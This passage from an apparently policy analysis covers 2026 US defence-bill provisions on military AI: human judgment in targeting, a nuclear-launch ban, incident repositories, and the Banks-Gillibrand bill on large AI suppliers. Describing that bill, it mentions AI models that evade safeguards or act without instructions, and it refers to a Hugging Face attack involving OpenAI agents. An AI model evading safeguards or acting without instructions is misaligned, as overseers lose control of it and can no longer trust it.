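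How much caution shortens a lead depends on whether it is a single pause or a permanent slowdown. Suppose American laboratories are nine months ahead of China's and each country produces a new generation of models every six months. A single three-month pause to fix security leaves the Americans six months ahead. If they instead add three months of testing to every generation and China keeps its pace, the lead is gone after three generations. It would probably last longer than that, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. Anyone calling for a slower pace should still say how much of the lead they would give up. Clayton has not said how large a lead would have to be to justify giving up any of it.

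### What Congress proposed

Meanwhile, Congress was considering binding rules for military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority accepted provisions on AI and autonomous weapons that largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House passed its version in July. In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill on companies that sell large amounts of AI to the Pentagon.

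| Proposal | What it would require | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Senate rules on autonomy and AI | Human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of how it selected targets | How much human judgment is "appropriate" |
| Senate nuclear rule | No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | AI could still help choose nuclear targets |
| Senate incident repository | Records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Someone has to notice a near miss first |
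| House incident programme | Tracking and repair of AI faults across the Pentagon | The Pentagon would be examining its own systems |
| House rapid deployment framework | Faster security approval and deployment of AI models | How much testing fits into the shorter time |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Incident reports and regular certifications from large AI suppliers | Which faults are serious enough to report |

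Lawmakers in both chambers accept much of the argument for moving faster. The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. The House committee's deployment framework would speed up the adoption of new models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, but also finds that lawmakers worry the Pentagon has not used the flexible buying rules they gave it.

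The Senate rules would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify more of what it requires. A commander would need enough information to monitor a system and a way to take manual control if it failed. Investigators would have a record of the data and logic behind each choice of target. If the law covered decision-support systems as well as weapons, such records could have shortened the argument over the school in Minab by showing which database entry put the site on the target list and how Maven processed it.

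The effect on waivers could be even larger, because the Senate committee would write the approval process for autonomous weapons into law and so remove it from the Barrier Removal Board's control. But the final bill could keep the existing directive's exception for urgent military need. Keeping one makes sense because troops facing a new kind of drone may not be able to wait for a full review. A narrow exception would name the official who may use it, set an end date, and require a report to Congress on each use.

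The nuclear rule is a categorical ban, but it covers only the decision to launch. A president might make that decision from a list of targets that an AI system had ranked. In June, Gillibrand proposed also banning the use of AI to select nuclear targets, but the committee did not include her proposal.

The committee also wants the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that these systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Hegseth has already cut that office's staff by about half, and the administration's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. A weapon could then wait months for one of the remaining testers, which would give officials a new reason to ask for a waiver. Congress would also need to fund the office to do this work.

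### The bill on large AI suppliers

The Banks-Gillibrand bill comes closest to filling the gap in the White House accord, because it would require companies to report problems to the Pentagon. A supplier would have 72 hours to report a national-security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that the information it had provided was still accurate and complete. It would also have to disclose who has access to its model weights and whether its models have ever evaded safeguards or acted without instructions.

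If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack by 27 July, seven days after identifying its agents. But the seven days begin only when a company discovers that a problem is "material", and a company that fears losing a contract may delay deciding. The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations, which could set a stricter or looser test.

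The bill applies to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, among other conditions. The four agreements of July 2025 would all meet this threshold if it refers to contract ceilings, but none would have met it at signing if it refers to money committed. Congress should specify in the text which measure applies, because the choice determines whether the bill covers the companies it seems intended for.

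Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks defended the same bill as a way to stop insider threats and protect "America's critical AI advantage". National-security arguments like his can support more oversight as well as less, because a government that thinks its suppliers' models are worth stealing has good reason to ask how well the suppliers guard them.

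### After the election

The authorisation bills stalled over other issues. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's bill, citing the war with Iran and total spending (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had voted for the bill in committee, but on the day of the House vote he said that supporting anything in defence now meant supporting a war "with no end in sight".

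On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January. Committee staff had been working on a compromise between the two versions since September, and floor votes were unlikely before December, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a Holland & Knight analysis dated 17 November. Smith was unsure whether Trump would sign the result. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the fiscal 2021 bill, but an override requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

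In early December congressional leaders were still negotiating to keep the government funded after 11 December, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. No final text of the authorisation bill had become public by 4 December. If this Congress ends on 3 January without passing the bill, both versions lapse and the AI provisions will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. Democrats could then write stricter provisions, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

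Democrats have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts and investments, and from January their committee chairs can subpoena documents without a new law. They could ask for a list of the Barrier Removal Board's waivers, the unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike and the redacted parts of the AI companies' contracts, although the administration could delay all of these requests in court.
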